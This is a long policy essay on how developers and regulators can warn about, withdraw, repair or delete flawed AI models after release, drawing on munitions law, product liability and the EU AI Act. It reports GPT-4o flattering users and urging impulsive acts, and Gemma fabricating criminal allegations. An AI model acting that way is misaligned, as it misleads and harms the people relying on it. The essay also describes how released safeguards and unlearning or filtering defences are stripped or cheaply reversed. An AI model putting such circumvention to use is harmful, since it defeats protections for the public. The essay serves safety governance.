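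Compulsory tracking would also work worst against deliberate misuse. Only the software that runs a model can track its use, and a fraudster can choose software that does not. Tse and colleagues see identity checks as one of the main controls that platforms and deployers still have after release. There would be a full record of a hospital that registers honestly, but a determined person can give a false name or get the files elsewhere.

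Registration that relies on honesty suits accidental flaws, because a hospital, for example, has no reason to hide its copy of a model and would want to know about a dangerous fault. Organisations that use a model on other people's behalf should therefore record which model and version they run, and tell the platform or developer where to send safety notices. They don't need to reveal what their patients or customers type.

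The case for tracking private individuals is much weaker. The AI Act exempts people from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, as Osborne Clarke's version of the text shows. A platform could still let them sign up for notices about a particular model, and store only an address and the version they downloaded. This would not catch someone who uses a private copy to hurt others, but a compulsory register probably wouldn't either.

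## Warning the people who still use a flawed model

People near a hazard need to know about it even when nobody can remove it yet. Protocol V therefore requires parties to protect civilians, for example by warning them, even before clearance is due. A developer that finds a flaw in its open-weight model may need months to train corrected weights, but it can publish a warning the same day.

### What a warning needs to include

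A good warning reaches someone who can act on it, names the affected versions, describes the danger and explains what to do until the fault is fixed. A general statement that the model "may make mistakes" is too vague to act on. If a model confuses two drugs, the notice should name the drugs, list the faulty releases and warn that models trained from them may share the fault. It should also tell clinics to switch off answers about medicines until they have installed and tested a corrected version.

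The developer should warn the clinic first, because the clinic can stop the chatbot. The clinic may then have to warn its patients, since repairing the chatbot does not correct the advice it has already given.

Naming the affected versions can be difficult. According to *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), 57 per cent of major versions and 65 per cent of minor ones were missing from their owners' repositories. Hosted models have a similar problem. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered names for specific versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times. A firm that used only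 that name would have to work out from dates and update notes which version had answered its customers.

People who have modified the model also need to know whether their own training removed the fault. The developer could include a few test questions in the notice to help them check.

### The American duty to warn after a sale

American product law has a test for when a seller must warn people about a danger discovered after the sale. It comes from section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of legal principles that courts may adopt or reject. A business that sells or otherwise distributes a product can be liable for harm if it gives no warning when a reasonable seller would have given one. A reasonable seller would warn if:

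- it knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume they don't know about the risk;
- it can get a warning to them effectively, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, in *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001), adopted these principles but ruled against John Lewis, who had lost four fingers to a second-hand snow blower in 1988. Ariens had made the machine in 1966, studies in the 1970s had revealed the danger, and Lewis had bought the machine in 1982. The court held that Ariens did not have to warn him because he belonged to a group "too diffuse and too large" for a manufacturer to identify. It also noted that Iowa had adopted section 10, that several states used similar factors, and that a federal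 appeals court had concluded that Nebraska would not recognise the duty at all.

The injured man's side did better in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell off the back of a golf car made by Textron. Three years earlier, the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars, but Textron's lawyer apparently did not pass the request on within the company. There was evidence that Textron knew which dealer owned the car, because the dealer used to ask Textron for replacement warning stickers. Textron could not have known who would ride on the car, but it could have warned the dealer. The judge allowed the claim to go to trial.

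It is unclear whether this duty applies to AI models. A company that gives away weights might count as a business that distributes a product, but a hobbyist probably would not. Courts have not decided whether a model is a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that a federal court in Florida let failure-to-warn claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed without resolving that question. The parties later settled.

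The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a template bill for American states that would settle the question for the most powerful models by declaring them products. Under its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model may be defective if the developer or another company in the supply chain should have known of a risk and failed to warn adequately. The warning must enable distributors, deployers and end users to avoid the harm. Hosting platforms that operate as businesses would count as distributors, so they could owe warnings too. Unlike section 10, the clause does not expressly require that the people at risk be identifiable.

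### Hosted models, gated downloads and anonymous downloads

How well a developer can meet the four conditions depends on how it released the model. People have to register or request access before they get the files in a gated download, while anyone can take them without giving a name in an anonymous download.

| Condition | Hosted model | Gated download | Anonymous download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known or knowable risk | Developer has complaints, tests and usually logs | Developer has complaints and tests | Developer has complaints and tests |
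| Identifiable users | Account holders, but not always their customers | People who registered, but not those they gave copies to | Mostly unknown, except modifiers who name the parent model |
| A practicable way to reach them | E-mail, or warnings sent to the software that uses the model | E-mail, if the address still works | A public notice, which existing users may never see |
| Risk that justifies the cost | Usually easy to meet, as contact is cheap | Usually easy to meet for registered users | Easy to meet for a public notice, harder for a wider search |

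A developer that hosts its model can warn users about a flaw and has little excuse not to. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company offering remote access can identify users and block them at any time.

A developer that gates downloads of its model is in much the same position as Textron. It knows which organisations received the model directly, and they can often warn the organisations they passed it to. If the software firm registered for the weights, the developer can warn the firm even without knowing about the clinic.

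Anonymous downloads more closely resemble the snow blower case, in which the Massachusetts courts wondered how, and how often, a manufacturer was supposed to broadcast warnings to unknown owners. A model, however, usually has a download page where the developer can easily post a notice that every later visitor can see. A lower court in the same case had suggested that a very urgent and widespread danger might require a manufacturer to warn second-hand buyers through the internet. If section 10 applies to models, a reasonable reading is that developers owe anonymous users a public notice but don't have to track them down.

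Section 10 may discourage developers from keeping records of their users, because a developer without records has fewer people it must warn. Protocol V partly avoids this problem by making record-keeping a separate duty. An AI rule could similarly require developers or platforms to offer voluntary sign-up for safety notices.

### Model cards, labels and advisories

Most warnings about open-weight models appear in model cards, the documents on a model's download page that describe what it does and how to use it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a card, and about three-quarters had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often gave general disclaimers and didn't describe the failures that testers had seen or the conditions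 that caused them. More popular models did not have better safety documentation.

*Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. The sample is small, and the researchers' keyword check cannot show whether the advice was useful.

Even an excellent model card is a poor way to announce a new flaw, because people are most likely to read it when they choose a model, and a later edit does not alert those who already have a copy. Thousands of code repositories refer to publicly flagged models, which suggests that repository labels have the same weakness. Security advisories work better for ordinary software because automated tools can compare a program's components with a list of faulty versions. Advisories also suit a dangerous file format, but a tool that checks version numbers cannot tell whether a retrained model still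 confuses two drugs.

Warnings also tend to disappear as people modify models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) collected 1,253 models and add-ons derived from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. After a keyword filter, an AI model judged that only 60 of their model cards documented any safety-related intention or measure. The filter and the AI judge may have missed some, and not every derivative needs its own safety measures, but a clinic that reads only the derivative's card would seldom learn much about safety. Laufer and colleagues found cards for only 67 per cent of the models on Hugging Face.

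Hosting platforms could help by making developers' guidance more visible, as Partnership on AI suggests. A platform could go further and copy a serious warning onto the page of every model that names the flawed one as its parent. Tse and colleagues report that China's national cybersecurity standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model.

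### What the EU requires developers to tell other companies

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to make information available to companies that intend to build the models into their own AI systems. This information must be kept up to date and help those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations. If a provider discovers that its model confuses two drugs, it should therefore add this to the documentation. However, the Act doesn't require the provider to send an alert, and the provider owes the information only to the software firm, not to the clinic.

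The Act's open-source exemption also applies to this duty if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Models with systemic risk are not exempt, but under Article 55 their developers must report incidents to the authorities, not to clinics.

The exemption makes some sense for routine documentation, since anyone can inspect a published model. It makes less sense for flaws discovered later, because the developer may be the only one who knows about them and could publish a short notice with very little effort.

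### Whether people act on notices

The best evidence on how users respond to notices comes from planned retirements of hosted models. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied changes to public code that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He estimated that 82 per cent of the replacements came after the shutdown date. Some of these applications may no longer have been in use, but many had stopped working. In one, a feature meant to identify dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

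Longer notice seemed to help. Developers made 89 per cent of replacements late when Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, but only 13 per cent when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants. But notice length does not explain everything. Developers made 97 per cent of replacements late for an OpenAI model with six months' notice, and replacing the Assistants API required rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead.

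A safety warning cannot wait a year, because the flaw is already causing harm, so the speed of late repairs is more relevant. Only 9 per cent of late repairs came within a week of the shutdown, 27 per cent within a month and 55 per cent within three months. Users of a flawed open-weight model might be even slower, since the old copy keeps working and nothing forces them to notice. But they might pay more attention to news that a model could poison patients than to a retirement date.

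Kim found that some notices went to the e-mail account of a contractor who had set up the system. He recommends putting warnings in the model's responses to other software and in system logs, where they can reach whoever runs the application. An open-weight model cannot add these warnings by itself, but the software that runs it could check a public list of serious flaws.

Projects that use open-weight models seem to change them rarely. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 323 software projects that used such models. The models changed in 406 of 2,814 transitions between releases, about a third as often as ordinary software libraries. Projects also tended to add new models without removing old ones. The study did not test how projects respond to safety warnings, but it suggests that many old models remain in use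 because nobody has reconsidered them.

### When a warning could help attackers

The developer should publish everything about the drug confusion at once, because clinics need the details and attackers would gain little from them. The choice is harder if, for example, typing a certain phrase makes the clinic's chatbot reveal other patients' appointments. A precise warning would help clinics protect themselves, but it would also show attackers what to type.

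The standard approach to this problem in software security is coordinated disclosure, which Drupal's security team broadly follows. After a private report, the maker gets a limited time, often 90 days, to prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public. This protects website owners who install the update promptly but leaves others more exposed, because attackers can read the advisory too.

That trade-off is worse for open-weight models, because everyone who has modified the model also has to rebuild their version. If clinics reacted as slowly as the late repairers in Kim's study, more than nine in ten would still be exposed a week after publication.

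The developer could reduce the danger by first privately warning hosting platforms and known modifiers. After giving them time to act, it could tell everyone which versions are affected and what the flaw does, without publishing the phrase. The notice should include a temporary measure that works without new weights. Cutting off the chatbot's access to appointment records would protect patients without revealing the phrase, but publishing a filter for the phrase would reveal it. However, a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it, and anonymous users are the last to hear about the flaw.

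The developer could also test a modifier's model for the flaw, if the modifier gave it access, and report only the result. Similarly, a state can send specialists instead of revealing how its fuses work.

Coordinated disclosure works worst when the person running the model is the attacker. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make an open-weight model help with a biological weapon. Corrected weights would do little good, because someone who wants that help will keep the old version, and publishing the method could do great harm. Tse and colleagues say that if a released model turns out to pose an unacceptable risk, the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem. They list checks by companies that supply DNA among society's possible defences. The developer should therefore give the details to governments and others who can strengthen such defences, and tell the public only that the risk exists.

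Developers have a commercial reason to call embarrassing flaws too dangerous to disclose, so they could abuse secrecy much as states can abuse Protocol V's exception for security interests. An AI rule could require a regulator or independent expert to approve any decision to withhold details and to review it on a fixed date.

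## Withdrawing, repairing and deleting released models

A warning tells people to stop relying on a flawed model, but it doesn't fix the model. Somebody still has to correct it or take it out of use, just as Protocol V requires the party in control of the land to clear it as well as mark it.

### Four remedies

Withdrawal stops further supply of a product, while a recall gets back or disables copies already supplied. A carmaker that finds a brake fault withdraws the car by halting sales and recalls it by asking owners to bring theirs in. An update repairs a product by replacing the faulty version with a corrected one. Deletion destroys the copies, and sometimes the training data and other models made from that data.

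| Remedy | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Ends all use, because users never had the weights | Closes the developer's download page, but existing copies keep working |
| Recall | Seldom needed, because withdrawal already disables the model | Depends on every holder's cooperation |
| Repair by update | Developer replaces the model for everyone | Reaches only people who install it, and modifiers must rebuild their versions |
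| Deletion | Developer can destroy all the copies it controls | Developer can destroy only its own copies |

Repair is usually the best remedy for an accidental flaw because it lets the clinic keep its chatbot. But removing something from a trained model is hard. Tse and colleagues report that methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge tend to hide it rather than remove it, and that researchers have reversed the effects of leading methods by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Correcting a confusion between two drugs may be easier than erasing a whole field of knowledge, and nobody will be trying to reverse the correction. Even so, after the software firm retrains the corrected model on its Portuguese letters, it should test for the confusion again in case retraining has undone the correction.

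### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model used in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the problem was clear from its monitoring and users' feedback.

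OpenAI fixed the problem in two steps. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid new faults. The episode lasted about five days, and users did not have to install anything.

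Most of the delay came from recognising the flaw. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The rollback could not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

An open-weight developer can copy the first step more easily than the second. It can publish a corrected system prompt within hours, and a deployer can paste it in without waiting for new weights. For the clinic, the developer might add an instruction to refuse all questions about the two drugs. This is a stopgap, because the clinic or its software firm has to learn of the instruction first, and a model does not always follow its instructions.

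### WizardLM-2, withdrawn within hours

Microsoft researchers released the open-weight language model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. They had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Slashdot reported that every Microsoft model needed approval from the company's Deployment Safety Board before publication, and that the board checked, among other things, whether models would produce violent or disturbing content.

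Microsoft withdrew the model within a few hours, but several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. One copy on Hugging Face, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, later showed 9,808 downloads in a single month. Its page repeats Microsoft's launch announcement and test scores but does not mention the missed safety test. The page also lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files and which the licensor cannot revoke at will. Microsoft therefore probably could not have used copyright to get the copies removed.

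OctoAI, a company that rented out access to open-weight models, put WizardLM-2 on its own servers almost as soon as it appeared. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", a name that customers who had read about the withdrawal might not recognise. After Microsoft withdrew the model, OctoAI ran its own toxicity tests and published the results. This was a sensible response to a missing test, though OctoAI had a commercial interest in keeping the model available.

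Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had skipped a test, not because it had found a flaw. The model was a further-trained version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral that people could still download. It is therefore unclear whether the surviving copies of WizardLM-2 made anyone less safe. But the withdrawal would have been no more effective at removing those copies if the test had revealed something dangerous.

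### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its training data

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a 2022 image generator that the company Runway created with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Its training images came from LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion links to captioned online images, which the nonprofit LAION compiled. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index included links to child sexual abuse images.

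LAION immediately took the dataset off its own website and Hugging Face. Eight months later it released a cleaned version, after working with Stanford and anti-abuse organisations in Canada and Britain. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that LAION deleted more than 2,000 links, about one in every 2.5 million.

Cleaning the data protects future models but did not change Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already been trained. Retraining it on the cleaned data might not have been enough either. According to the Stanford paper, as quoted by 404 Media, the abuse images probably influenced the models' output, but a model can also combine separate concepts it has learned, such as sexual activity and children. Removing the unlawful material does not prevent a model from combining concepts it learned from lawful material.

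Thiel had also asked for the model itself to be withdrawn, telling Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download." His report had named it as the most popular model for generating explicit images. Yet it stayed on Hugging Face until Runway removed it in late August 2024, days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the company why it was still there. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, so it gave users no safety reason to delete their copies.

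The removal also left an identical model on the same platform. Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* links to a copy with the same cryptographic hash as Runway's original. The uploaders say they kept the copy for technical reasons such as testing old models. Exact copies are the easiest to detect, and Hugging Face could have blocked this one by comparing hashes. The surviving copies had a known and serious problem, unlike those of WizardLM-2.

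### Gemma's removal from AI Studio

In autumn 2025 Google's open-weight model Gemma generated false criminal allegations against Marsha Blackburn, a United States senator, with fake links to news articles supporting them. After she complained, Google announced on 31 October that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try its models. Google said the removal was "to prevent confusion" because AI Studio was a tool for developers, VentureBeat reports. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface (API) or download the weights, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*.

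This withdrawal from one website made casual users less likely to ask Gemma factual questions, but it did not change the model or the products built on it. Blackburn objected to this in a second letter, published in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She wrote that developers had already used the same weights in hundreds of applications and that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, although the 200 million figure probably counts downloads, not people.

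Blackburn argued that Google could have prevented the false claims, because its hosted model Gemini did not repeat them when asked the same question. This is evidence that Google could do better, but not that it could have protected Gemma in the same way. A company can put filters around a model it hosts, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch such filters off, as Casper and colleagues point out. Blackburn also told Google to shut its models down until it could control them. Google could shut down Gemini, but not the copies of Gemma on other people's machines.

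Access to Gemma 3 through Google's API seems to have ended later. In *Gemma 3 API not working*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that their requests had started to fail, although the newer Gemma 4 still worked. One wanted the old models back because they had often done tasks perfectly. People who had downloaded the weights could keep using the model, for good or harmful purposes.

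### European powers to order a withdrawal or recall

OpenAI, Microsoft, LAION, Runway and Google all acted without a legal order. The EU's AI Act can compel some of these remedies, though carrying out a recall is harder than ordering one.

Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, Article 20 has little practical effect before December 2027.

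The Act defines a recall as any measure "aiming to" get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it, so a provider can carry out a recall without recovering every copy. The clinic's software firm can disable the chatbot itself if it runs the chatbot on its own servers, but may have to ask the clinic to do so if the chatbot is installed on the clinic's computers. Article 20 gives the clinic no right to demand corrected weights from the original developer, because the developer supplied a model and not the high-risk system.

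Article 93 lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any resulting commitments binding. It can fine a provider that refuses a request up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

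A withdrawal under Article 93 would work well for a hosted model. For an open-weight model, it would close the developer's download page but would probably not bind someone who had uploaded the files elsewhere, since that person is unlikely to count as a provider. A recall would be harder still. The Commission could reasonably expect the developer to publish a notice, contact the modifiers it knows about and send hosting platforms the hashes of the faulty files, but it would be unreasonable to fine the developer because a stranger kept a copy.

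### American recall and deletion orders

American law makes it harder to hold a seller liable for failing to recall a product than for failing to warn about it after the sale. Under Section 11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a seller can be liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order made under a statute or regulation specifically required the recall, or if the seller volunteered to do one. In either case, the seller must also have failed to act reasonably in carrying out the recall. The reasoning is that recalls are expensive and that government agencies can weigh the costs better than a jury in one injured person's case.

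This rule gives developers a reason not to announce recalls. A developer that announces a recall of its open-weight model and carries it out carelessly could be liable for the failure, but one that never starts a recall could not be, unless an agency orders it. A developer might therefore prefer to call its action a "deprecation", as Runway did, although there is no evidence that this was Runway's reason. The rule does not protect a seller from claims that the product was defective when sold.

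Government agencies can sometimes order a company to delete a model, but usually because of how the company obtained its data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The Commission alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had built from users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to delete models built from data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

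A 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over its use of facial recognition in shops, also required the company to tell third parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them. This is closer to what an open-weight developer would have to do. But a developer whose model anyone can download mostly does not know who has a copy, whereas Rite Aid knew which companies it had dealt with.

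Deletion orders punish a company for using unlawful data by taking away what it gained from that data. They would not help with a model that confuses two drugs if the developer obtained its training text lawfully. They could apply to a model built from unlawful images, but an order against the developer would not by itself require other people to delete their copies.

### Bans on tools made for abuse

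A government can instead make the tool itself illegal, whoever made it. This suits models that people have altered for abuse, because nobody would want to repair them.

The EU's ban on "nudification" systems began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that create realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the provisions, which forbid selling such a system, putting it into service or using it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

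The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the version of the ban agreed in May covered both companies that set out to make such images and companies that put systems on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. A company that builds an app on an open-weight image generator therefore cannot simply blame the developer of the weights.

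However, the ban may not cover the weights themselves, because it applies to AI "systems" and the Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs something like a user interface. An app that undresses people in photographs is clearly a system, but a file of altered weights on a hosting platform might not be, even though it becomes part of one when somebody installs it. The Act also exempts personal use, so prosecutors may have to rely on national criminal law against someone who makes such images at home.

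A British proposal dealt more directly with copies. The Crime and Policing Bill, as the government introduced it in February 2025, contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to create sexual abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Because the offence covers possession, every holder has a reason to delete the tool, and prosecutors don't have to show who made it. The offence was limited to tools made or adapted for this purpose, so it would not cover a general image generator like Stable Diffusion 1.5 merely because some people misuse it. That limit is reasonable, since most holders of a general model have done nothing wrong.

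### Why deleting 99 per cent of copies may not be enough

Suppose a field contains 1,000 unexploded shells, each equally likely to injure someone. Clearing 990 of them removes 99 per cent of the danger. The remaining ten can still kill people, but their number will not grow.

Now suppose people have downloaded an open-weight model 3,000,000 times, each download is one copy, and the holders delete 99 per cent of them. That leaves 30,000 copies, and any one of them can be shared again with millions of people. If each remaining holder has a small and independent probability *p* of uploading the model again, the chance that at least one of *N* holders does so is

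1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If only one holder in 10,000 would upload the model again, *p* is 0.0001, and with 30,000 holders the chance that at least one does so is about 95 per cent. Getting that chance below 5 per cent would require deleting all but about 500 of the original 3,000,000 copies, or more than 99.98 per cent of them. The real task is probably harder, because the people who want to share a forbidden model are also the least likely to delete it.

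This argument is much stronger for misuse than for accidental flaws. Someone who wants an unsafe model needs to find only one copy, but a chatbot that confuses two drugs can harm only the patients of clinics that still run it. If 99 per cent of clinics repair their chatbots, and the clinics serve similar numbers of patients, the harm falls by about 99 per cent. It makes sense to start repairs with the organisations that serve the most people.

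Clinics with a repaired model have no reason to go back to the faulty version, so copies that other people keep don't harm them. Removing only some copies of a model with an accidental flaw therefore helps nearly as much as clearing only some munitions. It may do very little against deliberate misuse, unless it also makes the remaining copies hard to find or use.

### What removal from the main platforms can still achieve

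Removing a model from the sites where most people look for it makes it harder to find. Thiel wanted to push Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the margins of the internet, where fewer people would come across it, though he did not expect to eliminate it. Casper and colleagues likewise write that ending service can make a model "much less accessible".

Refusing to host models whose safeguards have been removed should most affect people with few skills. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups. Ordinary users do not alter weights themselves, but they can download a version that somebody more skilled has altered. If the popular sites refuse to host that version, they have to find a more obscure source and trust its files. Professional teams can make their own version from the original model, so the refusal barely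 affects them.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made a similar point in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He said that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everyone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a tool for removing safeguards, replied that a model without them simply answers questions, and that using one does not mean a person intends harm.

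Large models also need expensive computers. WizardLM-2 has 141 billion weights, which take up about 282 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory. Most people who want to use a model that large have to rent access from a company such as OctoAI. If those companies stop offering it, casual users lose the model even if its files remain online. Ending rented access is less effective for small models and image generators, which many people can run at home.

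There is little direct evidence of how much misuse such measures prevent. The published accounts of WizardLM-2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Gemma do not compare misuse before and after each removal. None of these cases properly tested removal from a main platform either, because copies of the first two models stayed on Hugging Face and Gemma remained available for download. One WizardLM-2 copy had 9,808 monthly downloads, which shows that a developer acting alone cannot make a model scarce, but this figure does not show what would happen if the platform blocked the copies too.

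Hugging Face has enforced its rules unevenly. Its content policy forbids models designed to break into computers or write malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed one model that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found other models with similar descriptions still on the site a month later. The company did not explain why it removed one and left the others. In July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

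The policy is hard to apply to a model that merely lacks safeguards, because security researchers use such models too. It should be easier to apply to a model whose page advertises it for crime. Exact copies of a withdrawn model are easier still, since the platform can compare hashes automatically when someone uploads a file. The developer would have to tell the platform why it withdrew the model, and the platform would have to decide whether the reason justifies a block. A serious flaw might justify one, but a missed test, as with WizardLM-2, might justify only a notice on each copy's page until somebody has run the test.

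## Duties before release when nothing can be recalled

Microsoft and Runway could delete their download pages, but they could not get back the copies people already had. Failures like these suggest an argument for moving a developer's duties forward in time:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.
2. Duties that apply after release are therefore weak.
3. Most of what a developer owes must therefore fall before release.

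The first step is true for practical purposes, but the second is only partly true. After release, a developer can still publish a warning, a platform can block exact copies, and a court can order somebody to pay. Duties that apply after release can prevent much of the harm from accidental flaws but little deliberate misuse, so the argument is strong for dangerous abilities and much weaker for ordinary flaws.

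Duties before release also have a limit, because a developer cannot repair a flaw that nobody has found. But it can prepare for undiscovered flaws, and some later remedies depend on that preparation. For example, a developer cannot watermark copies that people have already downloaded, or consult training records it never kept.

### Why states left prevention voluntary

Article 9 of Protocol V only "encourages" states to take preventive measures before a weapon is used, and allows for their "different situations and capacities". Part 3 of the Technical Annex suggests that factories design their production processes for the greatest reliability and test munitions by firing them in a range of conditions. It also suggests that armies record when each batch was made and how they have stored it, fire samples from old stock, and adjust the expected shelf life if the results warrant it.

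None of this is binding. France objected even to including Article 9, because it did not want voluntary measures in a binding treaty. The negotiators resolved the objection partly by explaining the mix of voluntary and binding measures in the preamble. In 2010 the parties adopted a guide to Part 3 that had taken experts five years to write. They recommended it only as best practice, according to the United Nations' *Report on generic preventive measures* (2011).

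Switzerland's failed proposal on cluster weapons would have required every new small bomb to have a device to destroy it if the main fuse failed, and a feature to make it harmless if that device failed too. China, Russia and Pakistan had reservations about the cost. But China supported work on general standards for producing, transporting and storing munitions, so it objected to an expensive design rule rather than to prevention itself.

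Maresca thought that prevention would be cheaper than clearance in the long run, and that the new duty to clear munitions would encourage states to invest in prevention. An open-weight developer has less of this incentive because nobody can make it remove copies it cannot reach. Leaving prevention voluntary is therefore harder to justify for open-weight models than for munitions.

States have accepted a binding duty to assess weapons in advance. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Each state assesses its own weapons.

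The nearest equivalent to a self-destruct device for AI would be encrypted weights that run only after an authorised decryption step. A developer could then disable a model by withholding the key. Tse and colleagues consider such methods promising, but nobody has demonstrated them on the largest models. Many users also want open weights that no company can switch off, and these methods would take that away.

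### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

People can usually remove safeguards that a developer adds after training, so researchers have tried to prevent models from learning dangerous material in the first place.

In the "Deep Ignorance" experiments, O'Brien and colleagues searched the training documents for terms linked to biological threats. About 8 per cent of the documents contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter removed all of these. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments), with and without the filters.

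The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the harder of two tests of threat-related biology, which gave no list of answers to choose from, they did no better than chance. The researchers then simulated an attack by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Further training on ordinary text did not restore the knowledge, so someone adapting a model, such as the clinic's software firm, would be unlikely to restore it by accident.

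A filtered model can still use dangerous information in a prompt, and none of the defences the researchers tried withstood such prompts combined with hostile training. Filtering also appears to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as abusive language. It would not help with the drug confusion, because a medical chatbot has to know about drugs.

Someone who has the right data can also undo the protection cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter in the Deep Ignorance model would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues had expected the data to be the main obstacle. The research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create.

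That obstacle is much lower in some fields. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that analyse proteins. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but stayed about as good at other tasks. Training them on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. This figure excludes the cost of finding the data, most of which is public. The cost of retraining rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

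Newer methods try to make the missing knowledge harder to put back. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens, because unwanted material often appears in otherwise useful documents. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter whole documents and also train the model to be bad at the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

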